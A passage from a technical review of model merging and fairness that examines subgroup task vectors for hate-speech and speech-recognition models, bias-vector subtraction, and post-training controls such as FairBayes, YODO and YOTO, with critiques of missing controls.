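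Repeating joint fine-tuning with each text about men included twice would provide a direct comparison. If the resulting model had about the same gaps as the model with the men's vector added at λ = 1, reweighting the data would account for the effect. Training the original joint model for longer on the same data would show how much of the gain came from further training alone.

### Small groups and shifts in flagging

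The Native American result is based on very little data. Each run has about 31 test texts for the group, so the group's own gaps are noisy. The vector is also uncertain, because it comes from about 122 training texts, and a different 122 might have produced a different direction.

The researchers could train several Native American vectors on different random draws of the available texts and check whether all of them widen the gaps. They could also build vectors from 153 randomly chosen texts about women. If their effects varied just as much, sample size would be a better explanation than anything particular to hate speech about Native Americans.

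Adding a group's vector may also change how readily the model flags text in general. The groups differ in their share of hateful texts, and fine-tuning on a mostly hateful set can raise scores generally, while fine-tuning on a mostly harmless set can lower them. In the earlier threshold example, a general shift like this was enough to narrow both gaps.

Each group's flagging and error rates would show such a shift. A stronger check would be to move the joint model's threshold until it flagged the same overall share of texts as the injected model. If the two models then had similar gaps between groups, the vector would have done little that changing the threshold could not.

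### A random subset of the same size

The most important missing control is a vector trained on a random subset of texts. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding a vector from a different task can improve a text model's performance on a target task. An improvement after adding the men's vector is therefore not enough to show that texts about men caused it.

To build a control for the men's vector, the researchers would draw a subset of the pooled training data with the same number of texts and the same proportion of hateful ones as the men's training data. They would fine-tune the base model on this subset with the same settings, subtract the base weights, rescale the resulting vector to the length of the men's vector and add it to the jointly trained model at the same values of λ. Matching the proportion of hateful texts and the vector's length would rule out two of the rival explanations.

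A single random subset could be unusual, so the researchers would need several. They could compare the 0.034 fall in average DPD from the men's vector at λ = 0.8 with the falls from 20 random subsets' vectors. If group identity made no difference, the men's vector would produce the largest of the 21 falls about 5% of the time. The researchers should choose λ in advance and test every model on the same texts.

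Twenty fine-tuning runs of about 160 steps each would take little compute. Together they amount to fewer steps than five joint fine-tuning runs on the gender data, and Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that all their experiments took about 30 GPU-hours.

A random subset would contain some texts about men, roughly 23% on average, so a second set of subsets drawn only from texts about other groups would give a clearer comparison. If vectors trained on these subsets narrowed the gaps as much as the men's vector did, texts about men would not be necessary for the effect.

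The saved weights allow another test without any training. Let v be the joint model's own task vector, θ_joint − θ₀. The part of the men's vector that points along v is

s = [(Δθ_men · v) / (v · v)] v

and the remainder is Δθ_men − s. Injecting s only scales up the joint model's vector, so it adds nothing specific to men. Injecting the remainder tests what the men's vector contributes beyond that. If s alone reproduced the narrower gaps, scaling the joint vector would be enough.

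## Do other studies of merging find smaller gaps or larger ones?

Other studies find both, sometimes in the same experiment. The closest counterpart to the hate-speech work is a speech recognition study, *INTERCORRECT* (Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a recogniser separately on each of 18 demographic groups and merged the results. The merged models made fewer transcription errors, and the gaps between the best- and worst-served groups mostly narrowed. But the most accurate model had wider gaps than the original for age and socioeconomic background.

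### A speech recogniser merged from 18 groups

The recogniser has three parts. An encoder (Whisper-large-v3) turns sound into lists of numbers, a linear connector converts these into input for a language model (TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights), and the language model writes the transcript. The researchers trained only the connector, so the task vectors cover only its weights.

The data, Fair-Speech, consists of spoken commands labelled with the speakers' demographics. The labels divide speakers into four age, two gender, seven ethnic, three socioeconomic and two first-language groups, so each speaker belongs to five groups.

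Bravo-Bravo and colleagues first trained the connector on all the training data for ten epochs. They then fine-tuned a copy on each group's recordings and compared five rules for merging the 18 copies. Their method starts from a jointly trained model, as injection does, but it calculates the vectors from that model and adds every group's vector at once.

- Linear merging averages the 18 connectors.
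- Task arithmetic adds up the 18 task vectors, multiplies the sum by 1/18 and adds it to the joint connector.
- TIES keeps the largest 20% of the changes in each vector. For each weight, it then finds whether the positive or the negative changes have the larger total, and ignores the others.
- Model Breadcrumbs discards the smallest changes and also the very largest.
- DARE-TIES drops 20% of the changes at random, enlarges the rest to compensate and then applies TIES.

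Suppose three groups change a weight by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2. The positive changes total 0.6 and the negative one only 0.2, so TIES averages the two positive changes and gets 0.3. A plain average of all three would be 0.13. A group with a short task vector has little influence on which sign TIES keeps, so TIES may discard much of what is distinctive about a small group.

The measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER), the number of errors in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. The joint model's WER was 7.38%, and merging reduced it to between 6.38% and 6.77%, depending on the rule.

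Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1/18 should have produced the same model as linear merging, because both take the plain average of the 18 vectors. Their WERs were 6.38% and 6.43%, respectively. Rounding or a difference in the software may explain the gap, but it shows that a difference of 0.05 points between two rules in this study means little. TIES and DARE-TIES were also within that range, so only Model Breadcrumbs stands out as slightly worse.

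### Corrections for people in two groups

A model that works well for older speakers and for women may still work badly for older women. The second half of the method tries to correct such errors.

1. The researchers list pairs of groups from different attributes, such as an age group and an ethnic group. One list combines the groups with the highest WER on each of the five attributes, which gives ten pairs. Another contains the pairs whose task vectors have the lowest cosine similarity.
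2. They merge the two connectors in each pair and test the result on speakers who belong to both groups. Pairs rank higher if the merged connector does much worse than the better of the two single-group connectors. If the single-group connectors had WERs of 6.0% and 6.5% and the merged one 7.0%, the penalty would be 1.0 point.
3. For the top pairs, they fine-tune the merged connector on speakers who belong to both groups. The resulting change in the weights is the correction vector.
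4. They add the correction vectors to the 18-group model. Each has its own coefficient, and the coefficients in a list add up to 1.

The researchers tuned the coefficients by grid search on validation data, so the study is a rare test of separate coefficients, although each one applies to a pair of groups. As a control, they also corrected for randomly chosen pairs.

| WER (%) | Merged only | Random pairs | High-error pairs | Conflicting pairs | Both lists |
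|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.43 | 6.41 | 6.31 | 6.34 | 6.37 |
| Task arithmetic | 6.38 | 6.40 | 6.32 | 6.33 | 6.32 |
| TIES | 6.42 | 6.48 | 5.13 | 6.38 | 5.55 |
| Breadcrumbs | 6.77 | 6.44 | 5.75 | 6.48 | 5.63 |
| DARE-TIES | 6.43 | 6.45 | 6.34 | 6.33 | 6.34 |

The best result, 5.13%, is 30.5% below the joint model's WER. But for three of the five rules, the corrections lowered WER by at most 0.12 points. Bravo-Bravo and colleagues suggest that corrections help most when the merge has left strong conflicts between the groups' updates. It is hard to see why that would apply to TIES but not to DARE-TIES, a nearly identical procedure with nearly the same WER before correction. Repeating the TIES experiment with other random seeds would show whether the gain is reliable.

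With TIES and both lists, the corrections reduced average WER by about 25% for the selected pairs and 11% for the others, relative to the merged model without corrections. They were better targeted than in the hate-speech experiments, where most of the change from the men's vector was in other groups. The 11% is hard to interpret, however, because a speaker with five labels belongs to ten pairs, so someone in one selected pair can also count towards nine unselected ones. Some of the apparent benefit to other pairs may come from speakers who are also in selected pairs.

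### Lower error rates and wider gaps

Bravo-Bravo and colleagues define the gap for an attribute as the highest group WER minus the lowest. Most of their models had smaller gaps than the joint model. The TIES model with a WER of 5.13% had larger gaps for age and socioeconomic background, even though the average WER across the four age groups fell from 7.07% to 4.71%.

A gap can widen while every group benefits, which is the opposite of levelling down. If two groups' WERs fall from 6% and 8% to 4% and 6.5%, the gap grows from 2 points to 2.5. The study gives averages for each attribute but not each group's WER, so the worst-served age group may have improved less than the others, or it may have got worse.

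For attributes with only two groups, the published averages contain more information. Suppose one group speaks a share w of the words, and the two WERs are a and b. The overall WER is wa + (1 − w)b and the simple average is (a + b)/2, so

overall WER − simple average = (w − ½)(a − b)

The share w is the same for every model tested on the same recordings, so the difference on the left is proportional to the gap as long as every recording belongs to one of the two groups.

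| | Joint model | Task arithmetic | TIES, high-error pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall WER | 7.38 | 6.38 | 5.13 |
| Simple average, gender | 7.65 | 6.58 | 5.26 |
| Difference, gender | −0.27 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Simple average, first language | 6.65 | 5.83 | 4.91 |
| Difference, first language | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Task arithmetic reduced the gender and first-language gaps by about a quarter each, while reducing overall WER by 13.6%. The corrected TIES model reduced the gender gap by about half and the first-language gap by about 70%. These reductions are larger than the fall in overall WER, so the worse-served group gained proportionally more. However, the same model widened two other gaps.

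### Would more training on the same data do as well?

Bravo-Bravo and colleagues emphasise that merging used no additional data, but each of the 18 copies trained further on recordings that the joint model had already seen. The study has no baseline in which the joint model trains for longer on all the data.

The gradient account of merging suggests that this baseline could come close. Each recording belongs to five groups, so it contributes to five of the 18 vectors. If every copy trains for the same number of epochs, the vectors add up, to first order, to five times the update from fine-tuning on all the data for that many epochs. Multiplying by 1/18 leaves 5/18, or 28%, of that update. To this approximation, merging has the same effect as training the joint connector a little longer on all the data, and the division into groups has no effect.

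Rolland and Abad (2025) include some of the missing controls in *Group-Aware Partial Model Merging for Children's Automatic Speech Recognition*. They adapted a speech model trained mainly on adults to 117 hours of recordings of schoolchildren. Since most such datasets lack the children's ages, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the recordings into three groups of similar voices. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each group and one on all the data, then averaged the four. For comparison, they tried three random groups. They repeated the experiment with only the feed-forward layers trainable and with only the attention layers trainable.

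| WER (%) | All weights | Feed-forward only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all data | 9.95 | 9.48 | 9.46 |
| Merged, similar voices | 9.65 | 9.31 | 9.38 |
| Merged, random groups | 9.65 | 9.64 | 9.38 |

In two of the three columns, random groups did exactly as well as groups of similar voices. Averaging several separately trained copies was enough to reduce the errors, whatever the copies had trained on. The grouping mattered only with the feed-forward layers.

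When Rolland and Abad tested longer training alone, by continuing to fine-tune the feed-forward layers on all the data, WER rose from 9.48% to 10.14% and then 10.28%, which they attribute to overfitting. A connector has far fewer weights than those layers, so it is probably less prone to overfitting, and extra training might still have helped the recogniser in *INTERCORRECT*.

Ducorroy and Riad (2025), in *Robust fine-tuning of speech recognition models via model merging*, also found a benefit from averaging. They worked on speech affected by dysarthria, a disorder that makes words hard to pronounce clearly, and merged models from independent training runs. The word error rate was 12% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, within the 8 to 14% range that Bravo-Bravo and colleagues obtained by merging across demographic groups.

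The first drop in *INTERCORRECT*, from 7.38% to about 6.4%, therefore most likely came from some mixture of averaging and extra training. Merging 18 random subsets of the same sizes would test this. The later drop to 5.13% needs a different explanation, because corrections for random pairs did not reproduce it. The other two speech studies didn't measure gaps between demographic groups, so they can't show whether random subsets would narrow those gaps too.

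### When merging for other reasons widens gaps

*FairMerging*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examines the more common practice of merging models for different tasks. This can unintentionally widen the gaps between subgroups, even if none of the models was trained on a single group's data and average accuracy remains competitive.

The explanation starts from one of the models, called the target model, and the change d that merging makes to its weights. To first order, the gap in loss between groups a and b changes by

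(∇L_a − ∇L_b) · d

This can't exceed the length of d times the length of the difference between the two gradients. The bound in *FairMerging* also depends on how far the merged weights are from the target model and how unevenly the move affects the subgroups' losses. Suppose one unit of movement raises one group's loss by 0.02 and another's by 0.10. The gap then grows by 0.08 per unit, so a merge that moves the weights by two units adds 0.16 to it. The bound of Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues uses a single sensitivity for all groups, so it cannot represent this difference.

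The remedy's first stage makes the target model less sensitive to changes in its weights. The second normalises the task vectors and searches for coefficients using an objective that includes fairness. In experiments with several datasets, networks and merging methods, the two stages together substantially reduced unfairness and kept multi-task performance competitive. Because the first stage also changes the model, these results are not evidence that coefficients alone can control the gaps.

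The finding matters for subgroup merging too. Adding one subgroup's vector often improves results for other subgroups, but the loss for a small group with unusual data may still rise steeply when the weights move in directions learned from larger groups.

Normalising also keeps long vectors from dominating a sum. If two vectors are at right angles and have lengths 6 and 1, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the long one and 0.16 with the short one. Yoshida compared training settings that produced vectors differing in length by a factor of five to seven. Including a single long vector made every merging method worse, by up to 14%. Vectors for women and for "other" in the hate-speech data could easily differ by as much, because the groups are represented so differently.

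*Task Alignment* (2026) studied merging for varied vision tasks. Merging worked best for the two tasks whose vectors were shortest and most similar in length, and got worse whenever a task with a much longer vector was added. Simply rescaling all the vectors to the same length did not solve this.

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Checking that each model is fair before merging may not prevent wider gaps. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that such checks are not enough for systems that combine several decisions. They mainly study individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. They show that for any two tasks with suitable measures of similarity, some classifiers are fair separately but unfair when they compete for the same people, as advertisers do when they want space on the same page.

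They also give an example with groups. Everyone in group B has medium qualifications and a 75% chance of acceptance. Half of group A has high qualifications and is certain of acceptance, while the other half has low qualifications and a 50% chance. Both groups have an average acceptance rate of 75%, so the demographic parity difference is zero. If everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, the rate for B rises to 1 − 0.25² = 93.75%. The rate for A rises to 87.5%, the average of 100% and 75%, which leaves a gap of 6.25 points even though each decision alone has none.

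These results are about combining decisions, but the same thing can happen when merging combines weights. In a linear classifier, for example, averaging the weights of two models averages their scores. Suppose each group has two comments, and the classifier flags any comment that scores at least 0.5.

| Comment | Model 1 | Model 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
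| Group A, second | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Group B, first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Group B, second | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Each model flags one comment from each group, so both have a DPD of zero. The merged model flags both of A's comments and neither of B's, so it has the largest possible DPD. The two original models are more confident about A's comments, and averaging preserves that confidence.

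Dwork and Ilvento also show the reverse, that unfair components can form a fair system if they are combined carefully. Subgroup merging depends on something like this, since there is no reason to expect a model fine-tuned only on texts about men to be fair to anyone else. Testing the separate models therefore reveals little about the merged one, so a developer has to measure the gaps again each time the coefficients change.

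Another of their examples concerns people who belong to two groups. An employer notices that its job advertisements reach fewer women than men, because sellers of household goods outbid it for new mothers. It raises its bids for women until the overall rates match, but the extra advertisements go to women who aren't mothers, and mothers still see none. A merged speech model could have the same problem, with equal WERs for men and women but a high WER for, say, older women. The gaps that Bravo-Bravo and colleagues report within each attribute would not reveal this, so they have good reason to test pairs of attributes as well.

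### Subtracting stereotypes

Some researchers use task vectors to remove a bias rather than to serve particular groups. Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi (2024), in *Bias Vector*, trained language models on more than 8,000 stereotyped sentences about race, gender, religion and professions. Subtracting the resulting task vector, V, from the original model gave the debiased model:

θ = θ₀ − λV

They measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test. It checks, for example, whether a model represents sentences about men as closer to sentences about science, and sentences about women as closer to sentences about the arts. An effect size of zero means the test found no such difference. They also fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, to check that the model still worked.

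| λ | BERT, bias | BERT, GLUE | ALBERT, bias | ALBERT, GLUE | RoBERTa, bias | RoBERTa, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.776 | 0.675 | 0.779 | 0.733 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.779 | 0.534 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.792 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.678 | 0.311 | 0.473 | 0.272 | 0.737 |
| 100 | 0.202 | 0.367 | 0.201 | 0.373 | 0.411 | 0.370 |

At λ = 1, all three models became less biased and kept almost all of their ability to do the tasks. At λ = 100, all three were less biased than at λ = 1 but had lost most of that ability. The researchers had expected a large λ to reverse the stereotypes. This happened at first on some individual tests, but the effect then shrank towards zero as the models stopped distinguishing stereotyped sentences from others. The researchers conclude that the low bias scores at large λ do not show successful debiasing. Similarly, a hate-speech classifier that flags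 nothing has perfect fairness scores because it does not distinguish hateful posts from others.

The type of sentence used to make a vector also did not reliably predict its effect. A vector from the gender sentences alone raised ALBERT's average bias from 0.675 to 0.736, while the vector from all four types of sentence lowered it.

Subtraction has worked less well on photographs of faces. In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA module to recognise a sensitive attribute such as gender, subtracted it from a vision model and then trained the model for its actual task. They found no clear benefit. The later training may have restored whatever the subtraction had removed. Their vector also encoded the ability to recognise a group, which differs from a tendency to stereotype it.

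### Seven ways to merge away a bias

A comparison of merging algorithms tested the subtraction approach more widely. Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura (2025), in *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation*, applied seven algorithms to 13 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families. They first built a "bias-inverted" model by subtracting the full bias vector from the original, then merged the inverted model back into the original with a weight α between 0.1 and 0.5. For linear merging, apart from a step that rescales the inverted model, this is the same as subtracting α times the bias vector:

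(1 − α)θ₀ + α(θ₀ − V) = θ₀ − αV

The study measured any loss in performance on eight SuperGLUE tasks, which include reading comprehension and reasoning about causes. Each task's score is an average over the language models, and the table gives the average of the eight scores. The unmerged models averaged 0.613.

| Algorithm | SuperGLUE, α = 0.1 | SuperGLUE, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.608 | 0.600 |
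| SLERP | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| Nearswap | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| NuSLERP | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Karcher mean | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| DELLA | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| TIES | 0.456 | 0.456 |

Linear merging and SLERP, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line, reduced bias modestly on all three bias benchmarks. Nearswap usually reduced it further. The Karcher mean, NuSLERP and TIES sometimes went so far that the models favoured anti-stereotypical answers. Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura describe this as a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping accuracy. They recommend SLERP with α between 0.2 and 0.3, but contradict themselves on whether SLERP reduces bias more or less than linear merging at those values.

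SLERP shows a real trade-off, as it lost more accuracy when α increased. The four algorithms at the bottom of the table lost about 15 points at α = 0.1, when the merged model should still have been close to the original, so a fault in the set-up seems a better explanation for their losses. With TIES, the average score on one reading task fell from 0.854 to 0.214, but the same algorithm caused no such drop in the speech study.

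For Nearswap, the Karcher mean and TIES, all eight task scores are identical to three decimal places at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, perhaps because the software did not apply the coefficient or a normalising step cancelled it out. LLaMA-2 7B, the model from the hate-speech experiments, barely changed under any of the seven algorithms, and its score on one bias benchmark stayed within about 0.001 at every setting. Developers therefore need to check that a coefficient changes the model at all before using it as a control.

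Neither of these studies of stereotypes tests whether subgroup merging works. Their vectors come from text chosen for its prejudice, not from ordinary labelled examples about one group, and subtracting them is meant to weaken an association. The studies also measure bias with association tests, which don't involve decisions about real comments, so a language model that no longer links women with the arts might still miss more hate speech about women than about men.

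### Dialects, accents and medical images

Dialects are a natural test of merging by group because speakers of different dialects can differ more than texts about different groups do. *NileChat* (2025) merged language models for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Transfer between the dialects was uneven, and the Egyptian model did poorly on Moroccan tasks. The paper attributes this to Moroccan Arabic being further from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. A shared coefficient scales both groups' vectors equally, even though one group's vector may help the other group far more than the reverse.

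In speech recognition, merged dialect models would have to improve on a single model trained on all the dialects, which is a simple and strong alternative. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared such a pooled model with models trained on single dialects. The pooled model came close to each specialist on the specialist's own dialect, with an average difference of 8.42% in word error rate. Specializing in Egyptian, Iraqi or Maghrebi Arabic reduced performance on other dialects the most, so the task vectors for these three would be the most likely to interfere in a merge.

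A scaling coefficient can give good control when it acts on a single property of the output. In *Accent Vector* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, scaling a task vector made an accent stronger or weaker, and adding several vectors produced mixed accents. A fairness gap is harder to control this way because it is the difference between two groups' error rates, and the same vector changes both.

In medical imaging, researchers have trained models for separate demographic groups, but merging their weights seems to be untested. In *Fair Distillation*, Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024) trained a "teacher" model for each group and then trained one "student" model to imitate them. The student was more accurate than existing fairness methods, both overall and within groups, and had smaller gaps between groups. This gives some support to the idea that models specialised by group contain something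 useful for a shared model. But the student learns from the teachers' outputs, so changing the balance between groups would mean retraining it.

In *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a separate model for each group to maximise that group's performance. They argue that a single model often helps underrepresented groups at the expense of others. On two sets of skin images, precision and recall improved for several groups. *Fairness Without Sacrificing Accuracy in Skin AI* points out that this approach needs more computation as the number of groups grows. Merging would avoid running many models, but the merged model would have to keep the gains each group got from its own model.

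## How does the coefficient compare with other controls that work after training?

The common coefficient looks like a weaker control than the alternatives, although nobody seems to have compared them directly. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues compared merging only with joint fine-tuning and LoRA, neither of which has a setting for fairness. None of the experiments on the four alternatives below included merging. Each control can still be judged by how it works, and merging can also be compared with a trivial method that randomly overrides some of a classifier's answers. On face photographs, this method would narrow the gaps as much as merging did and lose less accuracy.

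### What a control has to do

A setting that changes the gaps is not necessarily a useful control. A developer would want five things from it.

- A steady response: moving the setting further in one direction keeps narrowing the gap.
- A useful range: the setting can change the gap by enough to matter.
- Carry-over: a setting chosen on validation data gives similar gaps on new data.
- Separate adjustment: the developer can change one group's rates and leave the others alone.
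- A good price: the setting costs less accuracy than a trivial method that narrows the gap equally.

In the hate-speech experiments, the gaps shrank fairly steadily as λ rose above 0.3, but varying λ across the whole tested range changed the average DPD by only about three percentage points. With injection, whether the gaps grew or shrank as λ increased depended on which vector was injected.

The coefficient does better on convenience. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) describe a company that has deployed a language model when a regulator tightens its fairness guidelines. Retraining would be too expensive, so the company needs a setting it can change after training. They require that a change take no more computation than running the model once. Merging meets this standard. If the developer has saved the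 sum of the task vectors, a new λ takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, about as much arithmetic as the model needs to process a single token.

### One coefficient traces one curve

A classifier for seven gender groups has seven flagging rates, and its EOD is calculated from fourteen rates, a true-positive and a false-positive rate for each group. If the task vectors share a common coefficient λ, that one number determines all of these rates. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the rates trace a single curve, and the developer can only choose a point on it.

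Suppose two groups have these flagging rates.

| λ | Group A | Group B | DPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The DPD falls as λ rises, mostly because the classifier flags fewer comments about A. If the developer thinks the classifier misses hate speech about B, and wants to flag 25% of comments about B while still flagging 36% of comments about A, no value of λ will produce both rates. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that a single coefficient cannot satisfy several fairness requirements at once. They chose a single coefficient because it is easy to interpret and merging toolkits usually use one.

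### A coefficient for each group

With seven coefficients, the developer would have as many settings as flagging rates, but only half as many as the rates used to calculate the EOD. The groups may still be hard to adjust separately if their vectors have similar effects.

Suppose that raising the coefficient for either of two groups, A and B, by 0.1 lowers that group's loss by 0.10 and the other group's by 0.09. Raising both coefficients by 0.1 then lowers both losses by 0.19. Raising A's coefficient by 0.1 and lowering B's by 0.1 lowers A's loss by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.01. To lower A's loss by 0.10 and leave B's unchanged, the developer would have to raise A's coefficient by 0.53 and lower B's by 0.47. The effects would probably not stay proportional to the coefficient changes over such a large range.

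*Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* contains a general proof of this for LoRA updates trained on different tasks. For small changes, a matrix J records how much each coefficient affects each task's loss. If the coefficients change by a vector φ, and no combination of changes leaves every loss the same, the losses change by an amount between

σ_min ‖φ‖ and σ_max ‖φ‖

where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of J. In the two-group example they are 0.1 and 1.9, so one direction of change is 19 times as effective as the other. Subgroup vectors probably overlap more, which would make the imbalance worse.

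The developer could use the same matrix to avoid testing every combination of coefficients. They could evaluate one reference model and seven others, each with a different coefficient slightly raised. Those eight evaluations would give a first estimate of all 49 effects, and the developer could then solve for the change that comes closest to the desired result. If the matrix resembled the one above, the developer would also learn early that separate adjustment was unrealistic.

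Another option is to learn the coefficients by gradient descent. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues decided against this because it adds computation and randomness. The timings in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* make the objection about computation less convincing. With LLaMA-3 8B, testing one value of a common coefficient on validation data took 3.6 minutes, so a sweep of ten values would take 36 minutes. AdaMerging, which learns a separate coefficient for every task in every layer, took 8.0 minutes per optimisation run and used 23% more memory.

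In a test on six visual question-answering tasks, AdaMerging kept 72.1% of the specialised models' accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a single shared coefficient. But it learns its coefficients by making the merged model's predictions more confident, which doesn't specifically improve fairness. To use it on subgroups, researchers would have to add a measure of the gap between groups that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the difference in average scores. Using more coefficients would also increase the risk of overfitting a small validation set.

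### Different thresholds for different groups

The most direct alternative is to keep the weights fixed and change the threshold score at which the classifier flags a comment. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) derives the best thresholds for two groups and introduces FairBayes, a method based on that result.

1. Train a model in the ordinary way to estimate the probability that a case is positive, given its features and its group.
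2. Choose the largest DPD to allow.
3. If the DPD is above that limit, raise the threshold for the group with the higher flagging rate and lower it for the other group, until the DPD meets the limit.

The two thresholds move together, following a single number k. If p is a group's share of the cases, the thresholds are

0.5 + k/(2p) for the group flagged more often

0.5 − k/(2p) for the group flagged less often

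Of the D-Lab texts about women and men, 72% are about women. If the classifier flags texts about women more often, then at k = 0.1 it flags a text about women when the probability of hate exceeds 0.57, and a text about men when that probability exceeds 0.32.

The men's threshold moves further because their group is smaller. The next text about women to lose its flag has a 57% chance of being hateful, so removing the flag adds 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14 errors on average. The next text about men to gain a flag has a 32% chance, so flagging it adds 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 errors (0.35 with unrounded probabilities), which is 2.5 times as many. But changing the flag on one text also changes the men's flagging rate 2.5 times as much as the women's, so both moves add the same number of errors for each point of DPD they remove. With any other pair of thresholds that gave the same DPD, the developer could reduce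 errors by shifting some of the adjustment from one group to the other.

k is the accuracy lost per additional unit of DPD removed. At k = 0.1, removing one more percentage point of DPD lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points. At k = 0, the first small reduction barely lowers accuracy. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, which replaces the earlier report, prove that this rate of loss keeps rising as DPD shrinks.

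FairBayes does well on the first two requirements. On the data used to set the thresholds, the difference in flagging rates never rises as k increases, so a simple search finds the right k without retraining. The developer also specifies the permitted gap directly, whereas with λ they have to measure it afterwards. If the developer sets the thresholds by hand instead of using the formula, each one changes only its own group's rates. But a threshold moves a group's true-positive and false-positive rates in the same direction, so it can't set the two independently.

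The disadvantage of FairBayes is that it needs a group label for every new case, while a merged model needs labels only during training and testing. A hate-speech filter using FairBayes would first have to identify whom a comment targets, which can be several groups at once. The law may restrict the use of group labels in decisions. The 2024 paper also derives optimal rules for cases where the group is unknown at prediction time, for several groups, and for equalized odds.

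### Training the setting into the network

Two other methods prepare a model in advance for many possible settings, and neither needs the group label for new cases.

YODO is closer to merging. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, train two complete sets of weights, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness. The developer later chooses a position s between 0 and 1 and uses the mixture

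θ = (1 − s)ω₁ + sω₂ = ω₁ + s(ω₂ − ω₁)

The right-hand form is task arithmetic with a single vector, but Han and colleagues obtain the vector differently. For every batch of training data, they draw s at random, use it to mix the two sets of weights, and compute the mixed model's prediction loss plus s times the difference between the groups' average scores. They then update both sets of weights to reduce that total. They also penalise similarity between the two sets, so that the line between them doesn't shrink to a point.

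Every model on the line is therefore trained for its own balance of accuracy and fairness. In subgroup merging, researchers train only the separate copies, so the models in between are not trained to be accurate or fair.

On income data and celebrity photographs, the error rate rose and the DPD fell as s increased, both gradually. In most comparisons, the single YODO model gave about the same range of trade-offs as 20 separately trained models. Training took 20% to 55% longer than for one ordinary model on four tabular datasets (36% on average) and needed twice the memory. Han and colleagues also tested versions for equalized odds and for equal true-positive rates.

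YODO is about 83 times faster than separate models at producing 100 settings on an employment dataset. According to the YODO paper's table of timings, YODO takes 4.25 seconds and one ordinary model takes 3.53, so 100 separate models take 353 seconds. One of the paper's headline figures mixes up these timings, giving 3.53 seconds for YODO and 425 for separate models.

YOTO, short for "You Only Train Once", feeds the setting into the network as an extra input. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, adapted it to fairness. A small side network takes a fairness weight c and produces two lists of numbers, a scale γ and a shift β. The main network then changes its internal features h to

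γ(c) × h + β(c)

with the multiplication done feature by feature. During training, c varies at random and the model minimises its prediction loss plus c times a smooth measure of the gap. Afterwards, the developer simply enters a different c. One YOTO model took about 105 minutes to train, compared with about 100 minutes for each of the 40 models that a conventional method needed to cover the same range.

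Taufiq and colleagues also calculated, for each level of accuracy, a range of gaps that a good method should achieve. These ranges contained 98% of the results from separately trained models. They also contained all of YOTO's results, but this is less impressive because the calculation of the ranges starts from the YOTO model.

In their experiments, near-zero gaps seemed much easier to reach on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments used to study toxicity, than on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, even at high accuracy. In the DistilBERT results, merging narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. If that is generally possible on comment data, the small loss is weak evidence of an advantage specific to merging.

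### Features that make thresholds cheaper

Sakata and Fukuchi's method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, combines training with thresholds. It is meant to address a weakness of FairBayes, which uses the scores from ordinary training even if achieving fairness with them greatly reduces accuracy.

The paper's main theorem concerns how much accuracy a classifier regains when the developer relaxes the fairness requirement. As the thresholds move from the values that give a DPD of zero back towards 0.5, some cases change their prediction. Each case with probability η of being positive adds |2η − 1| to the expected number of correct answers, so a text with a probability of 0.65 adds 0.30, while one with 0.52 adds only 0.04. The cases near the fairest threshold change first and add the most, so a model with many cases there regains much of its lost accuracy after a small relaxation.

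To arrange the scores this way, the method trains the network's last layers only to predict the label, while the earlier layers learn features that help with prediction and also move scores that lie between the ordinary threshold and the fairest one towards the fairest one. The developer then adjusts the thresholds as in FairBayes.

Sakata and Fukuchi compared the coefficient with FairBayes and YOTO, and with EPO and FairBiNN, which require a new model for every setting. They ran each method at ten settings, plotted accuracy against DPD and measured the area the results covered, known as the hypervolume. A larger area means the method reached better combinations of accuracy and DPD.

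| Data | YOTO | FairBayes | Guidance to Fairest-Boundary | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
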